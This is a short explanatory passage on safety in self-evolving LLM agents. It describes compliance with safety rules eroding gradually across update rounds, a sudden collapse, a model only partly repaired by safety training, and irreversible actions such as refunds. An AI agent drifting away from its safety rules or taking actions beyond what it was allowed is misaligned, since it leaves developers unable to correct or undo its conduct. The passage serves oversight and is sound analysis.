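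A developer who compares each version of an agent only with the previous one could miss a slow decline that a comparison with the original would reveal. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules in each round of updates. After 50 rounds it retains 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of its original compliance, although no single round looked alarming. Real changes are not always this regular, as the sudden collapse at round 60 shows.

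The most reliable way for a developer to undo a change is to restore a saved state. Safety training only partly repaired the Absolute Zero model, whereas reloading its old weights would have restored its old behaviour exactly. But no method reverses actions the system has already taken, such as paying refunds.
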